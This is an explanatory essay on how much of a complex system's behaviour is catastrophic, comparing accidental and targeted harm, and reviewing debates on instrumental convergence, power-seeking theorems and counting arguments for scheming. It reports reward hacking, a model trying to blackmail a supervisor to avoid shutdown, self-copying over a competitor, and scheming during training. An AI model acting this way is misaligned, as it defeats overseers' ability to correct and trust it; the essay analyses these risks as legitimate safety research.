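# How much of a complex system's behaviour is catastrophic, and what that implies for accidental and targeted harm

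## The question and a simple model of it

A complex system, such as a power grid, a computer program or an artificial intelligence (AI) model, can behave in a vast number of ways. Its behaviour space is the set of all outputs or courses of action it could produce. Some of these behaviours are useful, many are useless, and some would cause serious harm. The size of the harmful part bears on both the danger that the system will produce a harmful behaviour by chance and the danger that somebody will deliberately look for one.

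A system's harmful fraction is the probability that a behaviour sampled from it causes serious harm. It is defined only for a specified sampling method, because the same system can have a harmful fraction close to zero under one method and close to one under another.

"Serious harm" also needs a threshold. Catastrophic harm is harm on a scale that the affected society cannot readily absorb, though authors set the threshold at different levels. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about AI that matches highly skilled people at most mental work, sets it at incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a group that does theoretical work on AI safety, counts a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world.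 The arithmetic is the same for any threshold, as long as the threshold stays fixed throughout an argument.

### One junction, several fractions

A crossroads has four traffic lights, facing north, south, east and west. Each is either red or green, which makes 16 combinations. A combination is dangerous if at least one light on the north–south road and at least one on the east–west road are green at the same time. The two lights on each road have four possible settings, three of which include a green, so 3 × 3 = 9 combinations are dangerous. If every combination is equally likely, the harmful fraction is 9/16, or about 56%.

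The fraction depends on how the combinations are chosen, even though the junction stays the same. In normal use, a working controller alternates between two safe combinations, so the fraction is close to zero. A saboteur who controls the lights and wants a crash will pick one of the nine every time, so the fraction is one.

The result of weighting every output equally depends on how one describes the system, so the choice is not neutral. If each light also has an amber, there are 81 combinations, of which 25 are dangerous, and the dangerous fraction falls to 31% although the road is the same. Equal weighting is one of many possible measures, the mathematical term for rules that assign a size or probability to each part of a space.

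The unit of behaviour matters even more. Suppose the unit is a minute of signalling, and the lights (again either red or green) can change every second. There are then 16^60, or about 10^72, possible sequences, and nearly all of them flicker senselessly. Drivers would see within seconds that the lights had failed, and the junction would jam. The worst crashes require the lights to work normally long enough for drivers to trust them, and then to show green to crossing traffic while cars approach at speed. Only a tiny share of the sequences do this.

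Software engineers met this problem decades ago and addressed it with the operational profile, a list of the demands a program will face and the probability of each. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) sets out the standard calculation, which adds up the probabilities of all the demands on which the program fails. The probability of failure on a demand is the sum of O(x) × P(x) over all demands x, where P(x) is the probability of demand x in use and O(x) is 1 if the program fails dangerously on x and 0 if it does not. If O(x) is instead 1 when the program causes serious harm, the sum is the harmful fraction. O describes the program's responses and P describes the people who use it, so two people running the same software can face different chances of failure.

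The number of faults in a program is therefore a poor guide to its danger. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

How often large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make errors also depends on how they are used. In an evaluation that Zhao cites, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Someone who drew nine-tenths of their questions from the first set and the rest from the second would get wrong answers about 13% of the time, compared with 41% for someone with the reverse mix.

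Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calculates how much a change in use can shift the upper bound on a program's probability of failure after a given amount of testing. His example program has a common stretch of code and two branches, each ten lines long. If testers send 99% of runs down one branch and 1% down the other, and users then split evenly between the two, the bound rises about 17-fold even though the code is the same. Almost all of the rise comes from the branch that testers barely used. If testers split their runs evenly, a later shift to 99% and 1% leaves the bound unchanged. The real failure rate might change much less than the bound.

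AI developers often test a new model on difficult prompts, chosen because they made earlier models misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared that practice at OpenAI with taking a random sample of real conversations and having the new model write a fresh reply to each. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the random sample predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, and the difficult prompts 54%, which is close to chance. Difficult prompts are still useful for testing behaviour where someone has already found weakness, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will run into trouble.

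The Alignment Research Center suggests treating even a deliberate search by a red team, the people a developer employs to attack its own system, as a process that draws inputs. That process has its own probability of hitting a catastrophic behaviour, which may be above zero even if the team has never found one.

### Breakdown and harm to outsiders

Discussions of "failure" often don't distinguish between a system that stops working and one that does effective harm to people outside it. Many random changes cause a breakdown. For example, cutting a random wire in a signal cabinet will probably make some of the lights go dark. Effective harm to outsiders may require many things to go right.

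The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with an imaginary AI engineering assistant whose suggestions are catastrophic only if they have 20 specific features at once. If each feature occurs independently in one suggestion out of a hundred, the probability that a suggestion has all 20 is (1/100)^20 = 10^-40. An assistant that had made a billion suggestions a second since the beginning of the universe would have had less than one chance in ten trillion of producing a single catastrophe. The Center asserts in the same document that AI systems "cannot randomly stumble into catastrophic actions", because such actions are highly complex.

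The calculation does not establish this claim, because its figure depends entirely on the 20 features being independent. If one common cause, such as a corrupted instruction, switches on all of them together once in a million runs, the probability is at least 10^-6, which is thirty-four orders of magnitude higher. Some serious harm is also simple to cause. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and overloads it until it burns out. One ignorant decision is enough because the grid already carries the energy that does the damage. In general, fewer things have to go right for harm to occur when the surroundings supply more of what it requires.

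Tests of language models need to count gibberish and failures to refuse separately, because gibberish wastes the user's time, while a fluent answer to a request the model should have refused may hurt somebody else. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports 9,000 replies per model to the same 90 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its replies. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse 14.14% of the time.

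### The arithmetic of chance and search

Let p be the harmful fraction of a system as people use it, and let N be the number of runs, each independent of the rest. One run passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and all N of them do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one accident is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The expected number of accidents is N × p. When that number is well below one, it nearly equals the chance of at least one accident. If N is one billion and p is 10^-9, the system has one accident on average, and the chance of at least one is 63%. If p is 10^-12, the expected number is 0.001 and the chance of at least one is 0.1%.

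Now suppose someone searches for the harmful behaviour. At p = 10^-12, random search takes about 10^12 tries on average. If exactly one of a trillion equally likely behaviours is harmful, keeping a list of past failures to avoid repeating them at best halves that number. If each try also reveals which half of the remaining behaviours contains the harmful one, an ideal guided search needs only about 40 tries, because 2^40 is about 1.1 × 10^12.

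A combination lock with twelve dials of ten digits has 10^12 combinations. A thief who can only tell whether the lock has opened has to try them blindly, but if every dial clicks at its correct digit, 120 trials are enough. The thief's motives and p, the fraction of combinations that open the lock, are the same in both cases. An attacker with neither feedback nor prior knowledge of where to look does no better than chance.

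*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed a scale for how small a target is. It starts with the share of possible outcomes that the searcher would rank at least as high as the one achieved, and counts how many times one must halve the whole space to get down to that share. A share of one in a trillion is about 40 bits. Like any harmful fraction, the scale needs a measure on the space of outcomes. A commenter objected that it also leaves out the number of trials. This is a serious objection when comparing accidents with attacks, because hitting a 40-bit target may take 40 tries or a trillion.

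A simple search can find rare outcomes if it makes enough tries. *Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) illustrates this with random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single number exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000, but the largest of a million such numbers will almost certainly exceed 4.

To compare accidents with attacks, suppose that ten attackers a year each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Together they cause an expected 0.1 catastrophes a year. A system that runs a billion times a year causes as many by accident if p, the chance that a run accidentally ends in catastrophe, is 10^-10.

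| Harmful fraction p | Expected accidents in a billion runs | Chance of at least one | Accidents relative to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 10 | over 99.99% | 100 times as many |
| 10^-9 | 1 | 63% | 10 times as many |
| 10^-10 | 0.1 | 9.5% | equal |
| 10^-11 | 0.01 | 1.0% | a tenth |
| 10^-12 | 0.001 | 0.1% | a hundredth |

In general, the two balance when N × p equals the number of attackers multiplied by each one's chance of success. Ten attackers and 1% are invented figures, and better ones can only come from the record of real attacks. N is easier to estimate. A billion people who each make three requests a day produce about 10^12 runs a year, which lowers the value of p at which the two balance to 10^-13. So a system that is safer per run than its predecessor can still have more accidents if people use it enough.

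### Severity, shared causes and defences

The formula treats every harm above the threshold as equal, but two systems with the same p can differ in how bad their worst failures are. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded language models' errors by severity and found heavy tails, meaning that extreme cases are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Two of the models, Mistral-Small-4-119B and Mistral-Small-24B, made errors of severity 1.5 or more at nearly the same rate, about 155,000 and 146,000 per million questions. At severity 3.5 or more, the rates were about 2,500 and 750. Each model gave only some 4,000 answers, so the gap at that level is roughly ten answers against three and may be partly luck. The scale also measures how bad an answer is, and its "catastrophic" band (3.0 and above) falls far short of a disaster for society.

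Independence is the least realistic assumption. Copies of one AI model share their faults, and one faulty update can reach all of them on the same day. Suppose a billion runs fall into 1,000 batches of a million, and in each batch either every run does harm or none does. At p = 10^-9, the expected number of harmful runs is still one. The chance of any harm drops from 63% to one in a million, but if harm occurs, at least a million runs cause it. Anyone concerned about catastrophe should find the batched case worse, since a society can absorb scattered accidents more easily than simultaneous ones. Dependence also weakens the evidence from testing. Zhao warns that 2,000 linked observations may hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

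Defences work differently against accidents and against deliberate search. A filter that blocks a random 99% of harmful outputs divides the accident rate by a hundred, but an attacker who can keep trying will learn from its refusals what gets through. Alignment Research Center adds that users may search with more resources than the developer's own testers had. Once one attacker publishes a working method, the others' chance of success also rises above 1%.

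### Accident, misuse and structure

Discussions of AI policy have long used the same two categories, chance and attack. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote that the field sorted its concerns into misuse, where people use AI unethically and often maliciously, and accidents, where an AI system behaves in ways nobody intended. They objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes. Some historians hold that Europe's railways helped cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third, structural perspective for such cases, which they compared to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche instead of what set the avalanche off.

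The main AI example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that frequent braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

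Clarke and Whittlestone argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is a way of looking at any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. The simple model supports this view, because incentives help set its numbers for both accidents and attacks rather than adding a third category. Uber's engineers raised p when they disabled the brake. Competition between companies can raise N by rushing products to market, and a habit of publishing everything can raise an attacker's chance of success.

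Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, went further and asked people to stop drawing the distinction without caveats ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction). He argued that calling a disaster an "accident" makes it sound unpredictable and absolves developers who should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects reckless or negligent deployment by people who will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

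Several researchers replied that Krueger had misread the word "accident". John Wentworth associates it with a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing for them, and that calling a harm "structural" is what excuses everyone. Krueger granted that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes wanted a term for cases where an AI kills everyone although the people who switched it on did not want that, since newcomers tend to assume that such warnings are about villains. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident. Seb Farquhar placed the harms Krueger had in mind, which were negligent but unintended, between the two headings.

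Much of this argument is about connotations, and there the replies are more convincing. Krueger has a stronger case in what he later called his main objection, that the two words do not cover every case. Byrnes agreed, and gave the example of a war in which AI systems on both sides do what their generals want and humanity dies in the crossfire. In a comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post, Krueger also offered a finer scale, taken from law: intent, a known side effect, recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance one should have known about) and pure accident.

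Courts need that scale because they assign blame. An estimate of probability needs to know something else, namely whether anything steered the system towards harm. On that basis an accident is harm that nobody involved intended, however careless they were, and targeted harm is harm that some agent, human or machine, chose its actions to bring about. Misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of something other than what its developers or users intended, can therefore fall on either side. An AI that plans to do harm belongs with the attackers, whatever its makers wanted. (How many of the goals an AI might acquire would lead it to such plans is a separate question.)

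Shah and colleagues make similar distinctions. They call it misuse when the user is the adversary, misalignment when the AI is, and a mistake when there is no adversary. They add structural risks as a fourth area and accept that real cases will mix these. They judge severe harm to be significantly less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary testing and safety engineering work well when nobody is trying to defeat them. That fits the lower rows of the table, but they don't estimate p, and they concede that severe harm from human mistakes has been so rare partly because the bar for counting harm as severe is so high.

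In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Once AI systems act on their own, a person misuses one by telling it to do something, and after that first step misuse looks much like misalignment. He suggests the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs that tries to seize power illegitimately, and leaves open who is in charge. Merging the two cases makes little difference to the comparison of chance with search, because both involve search.

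In the exchange under his post, Krueger asked whether "intend" means that people selected for an outcome or merely that they could have predicted it. There is also a harder case between accident and attack, in which nobody intends the harm but some process selects for it. Selection is any process that keeps some behaviours and discards others by a criterion, which need not mention harm. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, observes that optimising a complex system often produces failures that surprise its designers, because the optimiser works from an imperfect representation of the system and the goal. *Poorly-Aimed Death Rays* makes the same point about very powerful optimisation, where a slight error of aim could do great damage without any wish to hurt.

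Williams and colleagues report a small real example, which they call calculator hacking. They class it as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by means its developers did not want. It appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Judged by intent, it is an accident, but if training rewarded the behaviour, chance alone does not explain how often it appears. Garrabrant states that any optimisation, hostile or not, can turn very small probabilities into large ones. A behaviour with a probability of 10^-12 before training can become routine afterwards if it happens to raise the score.

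## Whether most goals would lead to catastrophe

A system that pursues a goal compares possible actions and carries out the ones it expects to serve that goal, so its behaviour can be harmful even if very few of the possible actions are. Suppose an automated factory sends random signals to its machines. The arms twitch, the conveyor belts jam, and hardly any of the possible sequences of signals would hurt someone outside the building. Now suppose a very capable planner controls the same machines, and its only goal is to make paperclips. It will look for the rare sequences that turn a great deal of metal into paperclips, and in some of those the factory takes metal that people need. The harmful fraction could therefore be close to zero for random actions but close to one for random goals pursued competently.

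Researchers disagree about whether the fraction of possible goals that would lead to catastrophe is close to one. The usual reason for thinking it is comes from a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a forum post critical of the method, gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, a draw from it will probably be an X. Here the space contains all the goals an AI might have, and the Ys are the few compatible with human survival. Catastrophe in this debate usually means human extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which is far more severe than a burnt-out transmission line.

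### The case that most goals are dangerous

The argument starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an arbitrarily intelligent AI that wants only to dance the Macarena. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if people build it under anything like current conditions, pictures the possible minds as a huge map on which all of humanity fits into one tiny circle. In an essay that Gyges quotes and criticises in *Counting Arguments and AI*, Yudkowsky considers every mind that a trillion bits can specify. There are so many that, for almost any consistent property you can name, at least one has it.

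Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) adds that human values have many parts, and that a future shaped by all but one of them could still be almost worthless. In his example, a mind with every human value except the wish for variety would not get bored, and might replay a single ideal experience for ever. On this view, only a small range of goals would lead to a good future.

Fragility alone doesn't make an AI dangerous, because an AI with worthless goals and no control over the world would just be useless. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is meant to explain why an AI would take control. It holds that the same intermediate steps are useful for many final goals, including survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to acquire as much hardware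 as possible and to remove anyone who might switch it off. People could be a threat to it, and it could use their bodies and cities as raw material. Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a machine superintelligence, though Gallow notes that he hedges most of his claims and never sets out the full argument.

*Poorly-Aimed Death Rays* argues that an AI could remove people without having a reason to. In its story, an engineer in a cavern has to fire a beam up a long tunnel and destroy Jupiter. He can predict the beam's direction at the next power setting with 97% confidence. He tries thicker shielding, a quick off switch and several beams whose errors should cancel out, and each time he destroys the Earth. The author grants that the story doesn't prove that AI is like this. The Earth is also in the way largely because the engineer's employer insists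 on firing from underground. From space, most misses would hit nothing. Whether a slightly wrong goal is deadly likewise depends on what surrounds the target, so the analogy assumes, without showing, that a high fraction of near misses are harmful.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of the argument using a Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning. In this model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each state carries a reward, and later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward.

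Suppose an agent stands at a fork. One path leads to a single end state, A. The other leads to a junction, where the agent can choose between the end states B, C and D. Only the end states carry rewards, the extra step doesn't reduce them, and the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so there is a 3/4 probability that the best policy is to go to the junction. If A stands for "switched off", three-quarters of these randomly generated agents would choose to stay on. With 99 end states beyond the junction, 99% would.

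The theorems are more general because they don't require independent draws. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the 4 lies beyond the junction. Turner and colleagues use such rearrangements to define what is true for "most" reward functions. They consider two actions, where the futures open after one include a relabelled copy of all the futures open after the other, and no other action leads to the states in question. They prove that at least as many rearrangements favour the action with more futures as favour the one with fewer.

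They also define power, as the average value an agent could get from a state if its rewards were unknown:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward of the present state, V*(s) is the total reward the best policy collects starting from that state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because power should measure what an agent can still bring about. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the end state A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

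Turner and colleagues infer from these results that such agents would generally stop people from switching them off, if they physically could. They also conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. This conjecture is the step that matters for catastrophe, but Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that they offer no extended argument for it.

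Even within the model, the best action is not always the one that leads to more power. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case in which one action leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is the better choice for only a third of reward functions.

Thorstad's most effective objection is a puzzle he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single "switched off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. In the fork example, if nine dream states replaced A, the highest of the twelve rewards would be in a dream state with probability 9/12, so three-quarters of random agents would choose to dream. If the theorems predict behaviour, developers could therefore solve the problem easily by adding dream states. But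 if a sophisticated agent would recognise that the dreams are much alike and value them alike, the number of dream states would not matter. It is then equally unclear why it should matter that shutdown is only one state.

The same doubt applies to the fork. If B, C and D are near-copies that always carry the same reward, the probability of choosing the junction falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The result depends on how the world is described, as it did when the traffic lights gained an amber.

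### From open options to disempowered people

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate: that power would be useful for most goals, that most intelligent agents would pursue it, and that most would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Only the third describes a catastrophe, but arguments for it usually establish something closer to the first. Even the word "useful" needs more care than it usually gets. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis requires an account of what it is to promote a goal.

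Human examples show how much the three claims differ. Gallow could do more with a billion dollars, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Thorstad has uses for money but doesn't rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. One might reply that a superintelligence could get money and power with so few drawbacks that it would always try to. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply makes an assumption about the AI's desires of the kind the orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out.

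Gallow draws an agent's desires at random to find out what follows from rationality alone. The agent is no more likely to be pleased by one possible world than by another, and how much it likes one world is independent of how much it likes the rest. In a one-off choice between two actions, this agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the actions are.

The fork shows how this can be consistent with the theorems. The agent has four complete plans, which end in A, B, C and D, and each is best with probability 1/4. The agent is more likely to go to the junction only because three of the plans pass through it. Gallow finds the same pattern in a game that offers a new prize every day and ends when the agent takes one. With ten prizes, nine of the ten plans begin by waiting, so a random agent waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

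Counting plans in this way predicts an agent's first step, because many plans share it, but not what the agent will do after that. If one plan in a thousand disempowers people, and every plan is equally likely to be best, an agent with a random goal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disempowering people. Believers in instrumental convergence think the share is far higher, since so many goals would benefit from more resources. The theorems don't establish the share, which depends on facts about the world, such as how much an agent gains by disempowering people and how hard they resist.

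An agent can prefer to have more choices later without preferring to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most possible plans start with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires that chooses a whole plan and sticks to it will probably play.

Gallow finds two other biases. Random agents somewhat favour actions that leave less to chance, and in many simple decisions they favour keeping their current desires. In one of his examples, an agent can keep its desires and choose between two prizes, or change its desires and be certain to get a particular one of those prizes. If how much it likes each of the three possible outcomes is drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be its favourite. Two of the three involve keeping its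 desires, so it keeps them two-thirds of the time. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, also dispute the case for goal preservation, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require it.

These biases make some actions more likely than others without making any action likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, as Gallow notes, but few choose either.

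Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the thesis contains more truth than this. He ranks situations by the lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) they make available. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, as extra money or energy roughly does, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will take at least a small risk to get there. With some idealisation, staying alive offers every lottery that dying does and more, because a living agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do.

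Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that for such choices, no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will do. Which of two situations gives an agent more power can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the rest prefers the first situation, where it is certain of a satisfactory result, to the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second situation, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

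The case for worry is stronger if an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent in Tarsney's framework would find that attractive, unless it already expected to do very well without such power or the attempt would greatly set back its goals. The thesis predicts much less in a world with many strong competitors, where a bid for power is dangerous and rules out other good things. The answer therefore depends on how capable the AI is compared with everyone else, which we can't learn by counting goals.

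One agent can have power without taking it from another. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that whoever speaks up gets the toppings they ask for, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Even then, Gallow points out, an AI that got rid of humans might lose options, because other agents create many of the choices it faces.

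Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think there is a substantial chance that efforts to align powerful AI will fail, but they accept that the strength of instrumental convergence is still under investigation. They propose to strengthen the argument from it by assuming more about an AI's surroundings. If people constantly delete AI systems, replace them with better models and take the products of their labour, a desire for survival or power is more likely to end in catastrophe. They also observe that countries with conflicting goals often stay at peace because each can hurt the other, whereas people might have no way to deter a much more powerful AI. Both conditions could plausibly raise the share of dangerous plans, and neither requires most goals to be dangerous in every setting.

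### Goals that come from development

Developers don't choose goals at random, and several critics think this matters more than anything in the theorems. Thorstad gives the example of a man who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 possible arrangements of those values, a crime has the highest value, which is the same three-quarters as at the fork. This doesn't mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Adding more possible crimes would raise the proportion without making him more dangerous.

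Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has criticised the assumption that developers first build a highly capable system and then have to give it a goal. In practice, goals and capability develop together. A household robot that tidied the living room by throwing the furniture out of the window would be a failed product, and its makers would correct it long before it could run a city. If the methods that make a system competent also push it towards what its makers want, we can infer little about the finished system from the share of all conceivable goals that are harmful. But developers can only correct errors they notice, so Garfinkel's argument is strongest where capability grows in small steps and mistakes show early. It is weaker where a flawed goal produces good behaviour until the system has much more freedom.

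Gyges makes a related argument by comparison with creationists, who calculate that a working protein is too improbable to have arisen by chance. Their calculation assumes that each protein is drawn independently at random, but evolution modifies what already works. The proteins with which people see red and green, for example, are about 96% alike. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and from data that humans produced, so Gyges sees no reason to fear a random draw from all possible minds, most of which nobody could ever build. The comparison refutes the idea that a large space makes a small target unreachable. It is less reassuring about safety, because evolution reliably finds whatever helps an organism reproduce, including harmful traits such as venom.

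Some sceptics argue that only a small subset of the ways training can go wrong would be catastrophic, and that most failures produce noise or harmless oddity. On this view, an AI that has misunderstood its training might steer some situations towards strange outcomes, but it wouldn't steer every situation towards the same terrible one, because relentless pursuit of a goal takes a great deal of consistent training. People are evidence of this, since even those who want to finish their homework have to resist looking at their phones.

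Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, give an example that fits this view. A hospital's planning system asks a language model for many possible plans and chooses the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect that a longer search would find plans that fool the rating program, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than a plan to blackmail the administrators. This would be a breakdown rather than a takeover, though it would still be very bad for patients.

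Others reply that developers are trying hard to make AI agents persistent, because persistent agents are more useful. An AI also wouldn't need to be relentless to be dangerous. Genghis Khan was presumably distracted at times, and he still conquered an empire. Even if most training failures are harmless, the total risk can still be serious, because in the simple model a small p is multiplied by a large number of systems, and a single takeover would be enough for a catastrophe.

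How well language models understand human wishes is also disputed. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will often be misaligned to some degree, but an AI that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned and harmless. A catastrophe requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that values something else so much that it outweighs everything else. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

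A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will act. Cappelen and colleagues cite tests in which leading models acted worse than such answers would suggest. In one, a model planned to overwrite a competitor with a copy of itself. In another, a version of Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail a supervisor to avoid being shut down. These cases show that a model can understand morality and still act immorally, but the researchers set up situations that encouraged such conduct, so the tests don't measure how common it is.

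*You Are What You Eat* (2025) suggests how training could fail even if goals are not drawn at random. Training favours simple solutions and human values are complicated, so many sets of training data may allow a simpler solution that is dangerous. Objections to the assumption of random goals do not apply to this argument, because it relies on a systematic preference for simplicity. It does need separate evidence about which simple solutions training actually finds.

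### Whether counting predicts what training produces

The most detailed version of this dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* sets out a counting argument for expecting it. On this argument, an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well. There are therefore "more" schemers than honest systems that score well, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

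Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. A network overfits when it memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. There are far more ways to fit the examples and fail elsewhere than to fit them and succeed elsewhere, so by this reasoning nearly every network should overfit. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that match all the examples has more than 430 million digits. The share of these functions that gets more than half of the test problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Trained networks nevertheless do well on new problems.

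Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained such useless networks, which fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Some of them lay very close to a normally trained network that scored 98.5% on new data, yet ordinary training avoids them. This is strong evidence that training doesn't draw evenly from the functions that fit the data, so counting those functions can't predict its results.

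Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. Outcomes can be divided up in many ways, and different divisions can give different probabilities. A famous example is Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on its edge) is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the standard answers, which are 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the edge, 1/2 if it crosses a radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. All three methods treat the possibilities evenly, so the question has no answer until somebody specifies how to draw the chord, and "a random goal" is ambiguous in the same way.

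A defender could say that the principle of indifference works for fundamental things, and that an AI's goals are fundamental because they sit in a part of the network that could hold any goal. Belrose and Pope deny that networks have such a part. They regard talk of goals as a way of summarising behaviour, and argue that a machine able to pursue any goal equally well would be inefficient to train. Carlsmith replies that people clearly do act on goals they can state, as when they fly to New York because they want to be there, and that AI systems might come to do so too.

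Carlsmith also defended a weaker argument, which he calls hazy. If all you know is that Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it seems reasonable to give a good deal of weight to Chinese food. If you then learn that he recently went golfing in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, you learn that he likes golf, but not much about what he ate. Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit shows that training favours something. To conclude that scheming is unlikely, one has to say what that something is and show that schemers lack it. Schemers might have it, since they pursue the same goal in training and afterwards.

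This reply is convincing against Belrose and Pope's claim that the probability of scheming is 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't establish a low one, and their other reasons, such as networks' tendency to change their output gradually as the input changes, need to be tested before they can support a figure that low. But the reply doesn't justify the original count. Bob's lunch is easy to guess because restaurants are natural units that compete for the same customers, whereas nobody knows the natural units of AI goals.

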